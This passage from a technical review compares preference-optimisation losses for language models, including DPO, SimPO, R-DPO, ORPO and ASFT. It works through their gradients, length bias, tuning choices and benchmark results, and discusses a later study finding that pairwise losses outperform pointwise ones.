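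With unpaired data, where a prompt has only one answer labelled good or bad, the step is a multiple of $g_w$ or of $g_l$ alone. There is no second gradient to cancel the effect on features that any answer to the prompt would share, so these also become more or less probable. Only other examples in the data, or a correction such as KTO's reference point, can offset that.

Removing the reference model changes each pair's weight but not the direction of its gradient. The reference contributes only constants, so a pairwise loss without it, $f\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big)$, still has the gradient vector $g_w - g_l$. However, each pair now starts from the gap between the two log-probabilities in the initial model, which can be large, instead of from zero. In the invented pair, the chosen answer starts 4 behind (−40 against −36), which with the logistic $f$ and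 $\beta = 0.1$ gives the pair 1.20 times its initial DPO weight. A pair in which the chosen answer starts 60 ahead, perhaps only because the rejected one is much longer, gets 0.005 times its initial DPO weight and has almost no effect on training. SimPO drops the reference model and also divides by length, so it changes both the weights and the direction.

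## SimPO: a large reported gain, and the part played by response length

SimPO changes more than the weight of each pair, so it is a good candidate for a loss that produces a different model. In 2024 Meng and colleagues reported that it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings they tried, by 3.8 to 6.4 points of length-controlled win rate. For a while this was the strongest evidence that the choice of loss matters. Newer models have long overtaken the ones they tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but researchers have continued to argue about what caused the gap.

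### The case for averaging over tokens

One of Meng and colleagues' two reasons for scoring an answer by its average log-probability per token was DPO's mismatch between training and generation. DPO's implicit reward, used in training, often ranks a pair of answers differently from the average log-probability, which is closer to what guides generation. Under SimPO the two rankings always agree because the reward is based on that average. SimPO's reward also agreed with the labels of held-out pairs more often than DPO's did, which its construction does not guarantee.

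The mismatch may matter less than it seems. For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues sampled one token at a time with moderate randomness, and for ArenaHard they always took the most probable next token. Neither procedure ranks answers by average log-probability, as beam search does when it compares several partial answers. A model could rank two answers in a dataset wrongly and still write well, since it may never write either of them.

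The other reason is length. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the model gives both an average log-probability of −1 per token. The sums are −200 and −100. A loss that compared these sums would have to raise the chosen answer's average to −0.5 to make them equal, which would inflate the probability of long answers. DPO mostly avoids this because its pairs start at a margin of zero, but length still affects it. A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so raising every token's log-probability by 0.05 adds 10 to the log-ratio of a 200-token answer and only 5 to that of a 100-token one. When the chosen answer is longer, a slight rise across all its tokens is therefore an easy way to widen the margin. Dividing by length removes that advantage.

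Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between average log-probability and length on held-out answers. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which is similar to the SFT model's. The SimPO models still wrote answers 13% to 26% longer than the DPO models' on AlpacaEval 2 in three of the four settings, so a weaker correlation did not necessarily mean shorter answers.

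### Four settings and their tuning

The experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a Base and an Instruct setting. In the Base setting, Meng and colleagues ran SFT themselves on a public set of conversations, then trained on the answer pairs that come with UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setting, they started from the chat models released by Mistral and Meta and used pairs sampled from those same models, so the training answers resembled what the model would already write.

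The SimPO researchers suspected that earlier papers had tuned their baselines too little. After preliminary runs, they fixed the batch size at 128 and trained for one epoch with every loss. For each loss, they then searched four learning rates and the loss's own settings. DPO had three values of $\beta$ (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), giving 12 combinations with the learning rates. SimPO had two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$, giving 48. This tuning was more careful than in most papers, but a larger search is also more likely to produce a high best score by chance.

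| Setting | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | ArenaHard (%) | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 5.9 / 7.3 |
| | SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 6.0 / 7.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 | 6.3 / 7.6 |
| | SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 6.5 / 7.7 |
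| | SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 | 6.6 / 7.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 | 7.0 / 8.0 |
| | SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 7.0 / 8.0 |

MT-Bench has only 80 questions, with each answer marked from 1 to 10, and Meng and colleagues found that it separates the methods poorly. The AlpacaEval 2 result is stronger evidence. The standard deviation of a win rate was between 1.0 and 1.4 points for these models, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain gains of this size in the same direction four times. On ArenaHard the gain ranged from 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base to 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct, where the confidence intervals of the two losses overlap.

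These are the settings behind the SimPO rows. The last column, $\gamma/\beta$, expresses the target margin as a lead in average log-probability per token.

| Setting | β | γ | Learning rate | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | $6\times10^{-7}$ | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.56 |

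Both Mistral values of $\gamma$ are outside the general recommendation of 0.5 to 1.5. For a second version of Llama-3-Instruct, trained on better-labelled pairs, Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, well beyond their original grid. A developer with a new model therefore can't simply copy these values.

The paper also tested seven other losses, and most did not share SimPO's advantage over DPO. Meng and colleagues remark that many variants of DPO showed no advantage over DPO itself. On length-controlled win rate, six of the seven, including IPO, KTO and ORPO, scored below DPO in every setting. The seventh, R-DPO, adds a length penalty to DPO and beat DPO in three settings, by at most 2.3 points.

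Some of these deficits may reflect the hyperparameter grids. IPO scored 3.3 to 6.5 points below DPO, with $\tau$ values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. To be held equally close to its reference model early in training, IPO needs a $\tau$ of about a quarter of DPO's $\beta$, so the three $\beta$ values tried for DPO correspond to a $\tau$ of about 0.0025, 0.0125 and 0.025. If the training code followed the printed formula, three of the four $\tau$ values held IPO much closer to its reference model than any of the $\beta$ values held DPO.

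### Which component earned the gain

To separate the effects of length normalisation and the target margin, Meng and colleagues removed each from SimPO in turn, and later added each to DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Loss | Mistral-Base (%) | Mistral-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |
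| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Removing length normalisation from SimPO hurt performance the most. The model fell well below DPO in both settings and produced long, repetitive text. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because a $\beta$ of 2 suits per-token averages but is very large for sums over hundreds of tokens, and Meng and colleagues do not state whether they retuned it.

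On Mistral-Base, length normalisation alone raises DPO's score by 5.9 points and closes nearly the whole gap to SimPO. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowers it by 5.1 points. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Length and preference were strongly linked in the pairs for Mistral-Base, while the chosen and rejected answers sampled from Mistral-Instruct had similar lengths.

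That explains why normalisation didn't help on Mistral-Instruct, but not why SimPO still won there by 5.3 points. The relevant comparison in the table is between DPO with length normalisation and SimPO with $\gamma = 0$, whose formulas differ only in that SimPO's has no reference model. SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ scores 9.2 points higher on Mistral-Instruct and 4.2 points lower on Mistral-Base. Differences in tuning may account for part of both gaps. Still, the effects of length normalisation and of removing the reference model both vary from one setting to the next.

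### How DPO comes to write long answers

R-DPO came from an earlier attempt to address length directly. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and on the TL;DR summaries. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The DPO models still wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made the answers even longer.

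A mild bias in the labels can't easily account for a doubling. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the answers in the dataset, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward on answers the trained model wrote. The bias therefore appeared mostly outside the training data, and some of the overoptimisation seen with every loss in the DPO family may be of this kind.

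Their remedy starts from the RLHF objective, with a charge of $\alpha$ for every token subtracted from the reward. The derivation then runs as it did for DPO, except that solving for the reward adds the term $\alpha|y|$. The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.5 inside $\sigma$. At the start of training, that pair has 0.76 times its DPO weight, while a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter has 1.24 times. The added term contains no model probabilities, so it doesn't change the direction of each pair's update from DPO's. Length normalisation does, so the two corrections are not interchangeable.

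The penalty brought the models' answers much closer in length to those of the SFT model. At the same $\beta$, it made no statistically significant difference to the win rate as judged by GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers. Park and colleagues also compared penalised models with plain DPO models of the same average length, and the penalised models' win rate was higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Plain DPO could keep its answers that short only with a larger $\beta$, which held the models closer to the reference. The penalty lets a developer control length without also restricting the other changes that training makes to the model.

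In one dialogue run, DPO's win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch, by which time its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. The penalised run improved steadily for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

In Meng and colleagues' comparison, however, penalising length did not reproduce SimPO's result: R-DPO recovered only about a third of SimPO's advantage on Mistral-Base and less elsewhere. Length can also badly distort a ranking of losses on ArenaHard, which does not correct for it. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation), which has no reference model, sums token log-probabilities and adds an SFT term, beat SimPO there on Mistral-Instruct by 22.6% to 21.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and it trailed SimPO by 8.3 points when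 length was controlled.

### Adding one component at a time

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) broke more than ten DPO variants down into seven components and tested them in one set-up. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and built their preference pairs using Meng and colleagues' method, but ranked the answers with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, instead of PairRM. Most runs lasted three epochs. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B each judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.

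Length normalisation was the most useful single addition. It raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% with GPT-4 as judge, and by 3.6 points with Llama-3-70B as judge. The raw win rate under GPT-4 barely moved, from 42.3% to 42.4%, while the average answer became 10% shorter. Replacing DPO's logistic function with IPO's square function lowered the length-controlled rate by 2.4 points under GPT-4. Adding an SFT term on top of length normalisation lowered it by 4.4 points, and adding a target margin to DPO didn't help.

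This last result is odd if the margin is one of SimPO's strengths, but Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation. Subtracting $\gamma$ has the same effect as using an imaginary reference model that gives every chosen answer the same per-token lead over the rejected one. On this reading, the margin is a cruder version of DPO's real reference, which gives a different lead for each pair, so adding the margin to DPO helps little. Combining part of the real lead with part of the constant one raised the length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5%.

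In their direct comparison, SimPO's lead over DPO depended heavily on training time. After one epoch, SimPO led by 48.0% to 38.0%. After three epochs, with further tuning of both, it led by 48.4% to 43.7%. The raw win rates at that point were 44.6% for SimPO and 43.9% for DPO, a gap well within sampling error, and DPO's answers were about a quarter longer.

Meng and colleagues found much the same when they relabelled their Llama-3-Instruct pairs with ArmoRM. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 53.7%, against 48.2% for DPO, but both had a raw win rate of 47.5%. They concluded that a strong starting model and better data shrink the differences between losses. SimPO's remaining advantage with this model is largely that its answers win as often as DPO's while being shorter. On Mistral, by contrast, its answers were longer than DPO's and won more often.

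The two groups' DPO scores also differ, although both trained the same model for one epoch on pairs made by nearly the same recipe. Meng and colleagues report 48.2% and Zhao and colleagues report 38.0%. Part of the difference comes from the evaluation, since even before this training the model scored 26.0% in one paper and 22.9% in the other. But ten points is about twice the gap between SimPO and DPO in most of these experiments, so comparing a SimPO score from one paper with a DPO score from another tells us very little.

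Newer losses tend to keep the division by length. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that SimPO's MT-Bench scores were sensitive to $\gamma$, and removed both $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Its loss is the rejected answer's length-normalised probability minus the chosen answer's, about 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06 for the invented pair from earlier. It reports gains of up to 5.7 points over existing methods on AlpacaEval 2. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two answers steady, and improved on both DPO and SimPO. Its modified DPO also adds length normalisation, so the improvement over ordinary DPO could come from either change.

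### Results outside chat benchmarks

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama-3 models, users complained that the models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. The cause was mostly the learning rate. On the ArmoRM-labelled data, SimPO with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ scored 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.5% to 57.4% when the prompt contained no worked examples. At $5\times10^{-7}$, it scored 77.0% on GSM8K and 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2, below the 48.2% of their tuned DPO model, although DPO also lost accuracy in mathematics.

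*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) calls this a "seesaw" dilemma, in which the released SimPO model has the best AlpacaEval 2 score but does significantly worse on other benchmarks. The trade-off does not always occur. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, SimPO reached 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 against DPO's 67.8%, and both models kept their mathematical ability. The learning rate made little difference with Gemma, and Meng and colleagues could not explain why.

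A developer who wants a good all-round model needs a broader test than chat. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, compares the losses by their average score across its benchmark suite. The team trained an early SFT version of the model on UltraFeedback with each loss.

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | – | 55.7 |
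| SimPO, γ/β = 0.5 | 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO, γ/β = 0.3 | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
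| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |

Both SimPO runs made the model worse than before preference training. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT model, and the team used it to train the final models for one epoch with $\beta = 5$.

This was a sensible way to choose a recipe, but it compares the losses unevenly. The team made six training runs with length-normalised DPO, two with SimPO and one with ordinary DPO. The six length-normalised scores span 10.5 points, nearly twice the gap between the best of them and the worse SimPO run. Cutting training from three epochs to one raised the length-normalised score by 3.9 points at $\beta = 5$, but the team didn't try the same cut on ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2, which is within the range of the length-normalised runs at three epochs and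 the same learning rate. SimPO's batches were four times as large, so it took about a quarter as many steps as the one-epoch run of length-normalised DPO.

Settling the matter requires a test that gives every loss the same hyperparameter search. Gorbatovski and colleagues later ran one on eight losses, including SimPO. The starting model also matters. In a comparison of twenty variants with fixed settings, SimPO came last at one model size and first at another.

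## Eight losses tuned on the same grid

On the base version of Llama 3 8B, Meng and colleagues found SimPO 3.8 points ahead of DPO in length-controlled win rate. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with a wider search for DPO's settings, and the lead shrank to 0.8 points, which is within sampling error. The choice of beta probably explains part of the change. Meng and colleagues tried no value below 0.01 for DPO, and the best value in the later study was 0.003.

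The study appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 and used about 651 GPU-days. Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to know which feature of a loss matters when every loss is tuned on the same grid. They separate the score that a loss gives an answer (a log-ratio to the reference model, or the log-odds that ORPO uses) from how the loss combines two scores. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO combine them pairwise, while NCA, Cal-DPO, ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) and APO-Zero (a form of anchored preference optimisation) are pointwise.

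Although KTO is missing from the study, APO-Zero is a close relative. Its loss, in the log-ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Zero}} = -\sigma(\beta \rho_w) + \sigma(\beta \rho_l)$$

If KTO's reference point $z_0$ is zero and both its weights are 1, its loss on a preference pair equals APO-Zero's loss plus 1. APO-Zero's scores are therefore the closest the study comes to evidence about KTO, although in practice $z_0$ is often above zero.

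### A separate SFT stage and a beta for ORPO and ASFT

Like ORPO, ASFT as published has a built-in SFT term and no beta, so neither fitted the comparison. Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the length-normalised probabilities of the two answers and $o_w$ and $o_l$ for their log-odds. The ASFT loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log p_w - \lambda\big[\log \sigma(o_w) + \log \sigma(-o_l)\big]$$

Applying $\sigma$ to the log-odds of $p$ gives back $p$, so the bracket equals $\log p_w + \log(1-p_l)$. The SFT term $-\log p_w$ therefore occurs twice, once by itself and once inside the preference term, and the separate copy looks redundant. The argument is looser for ORPO, whose preference term also contains $-\log p_w$ when expanded, because that preference term depends only on the gap between the two log-odds and its other terms partly offset $-\log p_w$.

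Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B, using only UltraFeedback. They tuned the original one-stage losses over three learning rates, four values of $\lambda$, and one or two epochs. They trained the two-stage versions for one epoch of SFT on the chosen answers and then one epoch on the pairs, using the preference term either alone or together with the SFT term.

| Training | ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | ORPO, ArenaHard (%) | ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | ASFT, ArenaHard (%) |
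|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then the full loss | 13.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then the preference term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled. On that benchmark, SFT alone scored 6.7% and DPO after SFT scored 23.4%, so the change brought ORPO level with DPO. The middle row shows that a separate SFT stage did not help while the second stage kept the SFT term. Presumably the term pulled the model towards the chosen answers and so weakened the contrast with the rejected ones.

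The SFT stage can be short. In a later experiment, the group ran it on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a public set of about 208,000 conversations, before applying each loss. Going from 3% to 5% of the conversations more than doubled the final AlpacaEval 2 score, and 10% gave nearly the same score as the full set. No loss scored as well when it started from the raw base model.

Next they added beta, which multiplies the log-odds inside $\sigma$, whereas $\lambda$ multiplies the whole preference term. The original losses correspond to $\beta = 1$. With other settings held at their best values for $\beta = 1$, tuning beta on Llama 3.1 8B raised length-controlled win rate by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On summarisation with a 3B model, it gained 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

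ASFT gained more than ORPO because a smaller beta turns it into a properly contrastive loss. In the invented pair, the average log-probabilities of −1.90 and −1.56 correspond to $p_w \approx 0.15$ and $p_l \approx 0.21$. At $\beta = 1$, ASFT's preference term pushes the chosen answer up 3.8 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, so it works mostly as SFT. At $\beta = 0.1$, ASFT's best value on the 8B model, the ratio is 1.08. ORPO's two pushes are nearly equal at any beta, so it had less to gain.

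### The search and its limits

In the main comparison every loss began from an SFT model and trained for one epoch in batches of 128 pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six betas for each loss and, with some exceptions, four learning rates between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. They used three kinds of data:

- about 73,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries, for Llama 3.2 3B
- about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, for Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B
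- about 53,000 pairs of step-by-step mathematics solutions, for Qwen 2.5 at 7B and 14B

The grid was not quite the same for all eight losses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the group tried seven combinations of settings for SimPO, with a single learning rate and $\gamma/\beta$ fixed at 0.5. It tried 18 each for DPO and IPO, skipping the lowest learning rate because both losses had given worse results as the rate fell. ORPO, ASFT and Cal-DPO had 24 each, APO-Zero 28 and NCA 36. Since the pointwise losses had the larger searches overall, an uneven search can't explain a lead for the pairwise ones.

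A bigger worry is that many of the best settings lie at the edge of the grid. On the 8B model, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest learning rate, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest. On Qwen 14B, seven of the eight losses did best at the lowest rate. A wider grid could have narrowed or widened the gaps between losses.

The best beta varied greatly from task to task. For DPO it was 0.05 on summarisation, 0.01 and 0.003 on UltraFeedback with the 3B and 8B Llama models, 0.005 with Mistral, and 0.1 and 0.05 on mathematics with the smaller and larger Qwen models, a more than thirtyfold range. The customary 0.1 was best in only one of these six set-ups. The ratio of learning rate to beta was a more consistent guide, since for each loss its relation to quality looked much the same on the 3B and 8B Llama models. Losses with a reference model tolerated poor settings better, but their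 best scores were no higher.

### Summaries, chat and mathematics

For summarisation, GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 500 Reddit posts with reference summaries. The UltraFeedback columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on ArenaHard. All figures are percentages, measured at each loss's best settings.

| Loss | Type | TL;DR, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | ArenaHard, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | ArenaHard, 8B |
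|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
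| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 4.8 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven losses had win rates between 90% and 93% against the reference summaries, and the best of them was pointwise. The standard error of such a win rate is about 1.3 points, so only ASFT, the eighth loss, differs clearly from the others. Win rates this high also leave little room for one loss to outdo another.

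The 3B model shows no clear separation between individual losses on UltraFeedback either. The length-controlled scores span 1.1 points, and most confidence intervals overlap. However, the pairwise losses are slightly ahead on ArenaHard.

With the 8B model, the worst pairwise loss beat the best pointwise loss by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. On average, the pairwise losses scored 5.1 points higher than the pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 points higher on ArenaHard, while the pairwise losses differed among themselves by 1.4 and 2.5 points. The pairwise losses also gave better scores for a given KL divergence, so they didn't win simply by moving the model further from the reference model. They also beat the pointwise losses on Mistral 7B.

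Each score in the table comes from the configuration that did best on that same benchmark, which favours lucky runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore also averaged the three best configurations of every loss on the 8B model. Every pairwise loss still averaged higher than every pointwise one. The lowest pairwise average was ORPO's 25.7%, and the highest pointwise average was Cal-DPO's 22.8%. ORPO fell from first place overall to last among the pairwise losses, so its narrow win in the table means little. Its lead in raw win rate is larger, 28.6% against DPO's 23.7%, but this may come from longer answers, since the lead mostly disappears once length is controlled for.

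The mathematics tests need no AI judge. The table gives the mean percentage score over six tests, then the 14B model's scores on two of them. MATH500 has 500 problems, which are harder than GSM8K's. The last four rows cover two other losses, AlphaPO and the forward-KL version of f-DPO, with each loss's score used in both a pairwise and a pointwise formula.

| Loss | Type | Mean, 7B | Mean, 14B | GSM8K, 14B | MATH500, 14B |
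|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 22.2 | 24.0 | 71.6 | 40.1 |
| DPO | pairwise | 30.2 | 32.8 | 87.3 | 54.7 |
| IPO | pairwise | 30.0 | 32.3 | 86.6 | 54.2 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 28.9 | 31.5 | 85.9 | 54.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 29.7 | 32.8 | 86.9 | 55.0 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28.4 | 30.8 | 87.2 | 50.5 |
| NCA | pointwise | 28.6 | 30.8 | 86.9 | 50.3 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 29.4 | 31.0 | 87.6 | 51.2 |
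| ASFT | pointwise | 29.0 | 30.8 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| AlphaPO score | pairwise | 29.5 | 31.6 | 86.9 | 52.8 |
| AlphaPO score | pointwise | 29.2 | 29.2 | 81.7 | 50.3 |
| Forward-KL score | pairwise | 26.7 | 28.4 | 82.2 | 47.2 |
| Forward-KL score | pointwise | 26.4 | 27.5 | 81.3 | 46.6 |

At 7B the scores of the pairwise and pointwise groups overlap, with SimPO below two of the pointwise losses. At 14B the four established pairwise losses all have higher means than the four pointwise ones, but the average gap is only 1.5 points. Preference training with any of these eight losses raised the mean by about seven to nine points. The gap between the groups also depends on the test. On MATH500 they are at least three points apart, whereas on GSM8K Cal-DPO scores highest. On the hardest tests, two years of the AIME mathematics competition, no loss reached 3%.

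### How strong is the case against pointwise losses?

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a permutation test on the Llama results to check whether the grouping could be due to chance. The test counts how many of the 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four produce a gap at least as large as the real one. On the 8B model, only the real division did so on AlpacaEval 2 (with and without length control), ArenaHard, and MT-Bench judged by Kimi K2.5, a model from a different developer. This gives $p = 1/70 \approx 0.014$.

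That is the smallest p-value the test can produce, and it appears whenever all four pairwise losses score above all four pointwise ones, whatever the size of the gap. The 3B results also gave this value on ArenaHard and on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate, with gaps of only 1.4 and 1.5 points. The 3B p-values were 0.057 for length-controlled scores and 0.443 for MT-Bench. The size of the gap on the 8B model is more informative than its p-value.

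The test also treats the eight losses as interchangeable cases, but DPO, SimPO and ORPO apply the same logistic function to different scores. If that function has some other advantage, the test counts it three times. The four benchmarks all grade the same trained models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four separate experiments. In the mathematics results, scores varied by at most 0.7 points across four random seeds, but the untrained base model's scores varied too, so the seeds seem to have changed how answers were sampled, not how the models were trained.

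The matched comparisons are better evidence, since they keep the score fixed and change only how the loss uses it. ORPO and ASFT share the log-odds score, and ASFT finished 7.4 points below ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B and 2.0 points below it on mathematics with Qwen 14B. The same change lowered results on Qwen 14B by 2.4 points with the AlphaPO score and 0.9 points with the forward-KL score. At 7B all three differences were 0.6 points or less, though all in the same direction.

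*MPPO* (2024), a separate study, found a similar result. It extended preference training to several rejected answers per prompt and compared pairwise, pointwise and listwise versions of its own loss. The pairwise version did best on both MT-Bench and ArenaHard. With the pointwise version, the average likelihoods of all the answers rose together.

Gorbatovski and colleagues go further and call the choice of score secondary, which is fair for log-ratios and log-odds but too strong as a general rule. DPO and ORPO, which use those two scores, are within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2 and level on mathematics at 14B. But replacing DPO's score with the forward-KL score, in the same pairwise formula, lowered performance by 4.4 points at 14B, more than any of the three switches from pairwise to pointwise did at that size. Gorbatovski and colleagues expected the forward-KL score to do badly,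 as it had in earlier work, but a poor score can still matter more than the choice between pairwise and pointwise.

### The prompt-bias explanation

Suppose a model gives the chosen answer a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1, and training then lowers both by 2, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's logistic loss on the difference is 0.127 both times. A pointwise loss of ASFT's form, $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$, falls from 1.36 to 0.63. The pointwise loss therefore gives the model an incentive to shift both scores together, even though this doesn't help it tell a good answer from a bad one.

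Gorbatovski and colleagues call the average score of a prompt's answers its prompt-specific bias. This bias can easily differ between prompts. Training might, for example, make all answers to a coding question more probable and all answers to a request for a poem less probable. To measure a loss's incentive to shift the bias, they add up the loss's derivatives with respect to the scores of all the answers to a prompt. For a pairwise loss the sum is always zero, because the two derivatives from each pair are equal in size and opposite in sign. For the ASFT-type loss, a pair contributes $\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$, which is 0.68 at scores of 3 and 1 and zero only when $r_w = -r_l$.

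The rest of the argument is that evening out the levels and ranking the answers compete for the model's capacity. If the task is easy for the model, it can do both, and the pointwise loss does no harm. If the model is too weak for the task, it can't make the levels even anyway, so it wastes little capacity on them. In between, a model trained with a pointwise loss evens out the levels with capacity it could have used for ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues place summarisation with the 3B model at the easy end, UltraFeedback with the 3B model at the hard end and UltraFeedback with the 8B model in the middle.

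They tested this on an artificial problem with 2,000 prompts. Each prompt was a random number between 0 and 1, with two answers of random quality. In the biased version, both answers to every prompt below 0.5 received a bonus of 0.9. Tiny neural networks with one to eight hidden units learned to score the answers, over 1,000 random repetitions. The score family has no effect in this setup, so DPO, SimPO and ORPO become the same loss.

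Without the bonus, every loss ranked the answers equally well at every network size. With it, the losses performed similarly at one hidden unit, the pairwise ones did better at three, and the difference disappeared above four. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tracked the intraclass correlation, which here ranges from −1, when scores vary only between answers to the same prompt, to 1, when they vary only between prompts. The correlation fell under pointwise losses and levelled off higher under pairwise ones, so the networks were indeed removing the bias.

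The toy problem shows that the mechanism can work, but its setup favours the theory. The network receives each answer's quality, including the bonus, as an input, and the answer with the higher number nearly always wins. The network could rank almost every pair correctly by outputting that number unchanged, so the only hard part is evening out the levels, whereas for a language model the ranking is also hard.

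On the real models, the intraclass correlation was higher for pairwise losses with Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, which is consistent with the explanation. The results for the 3B model were mixed on both tasks. The summarisation result fits the explanation poorly, because a model with spare capacity should remove the bias under a pointwise loss and show a clearly lower correlation. Even the 8B result shows only that pointwise training evens out the levels, not that this caused the five-point drop.

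The tuned betas raise a further difficulty, because Cal-DPO did best on the 8B model at $\beta = 0.0003$. That value puts its targets for the two log-ratios at about +1,667 and −1,667, so far away that the loss pushes the two answers of the invented pair with almost exactly equal force, as DPO does. If both log-ratios had fallen by another 100, the push on the chosen answer would be 13% stronger than the push on the rejected one. Even a small imbalance could matter, because the part that the two answers' gradients share would no longer fully cancel. But nobody has measured whether the remainder is large enough to explain the gap.

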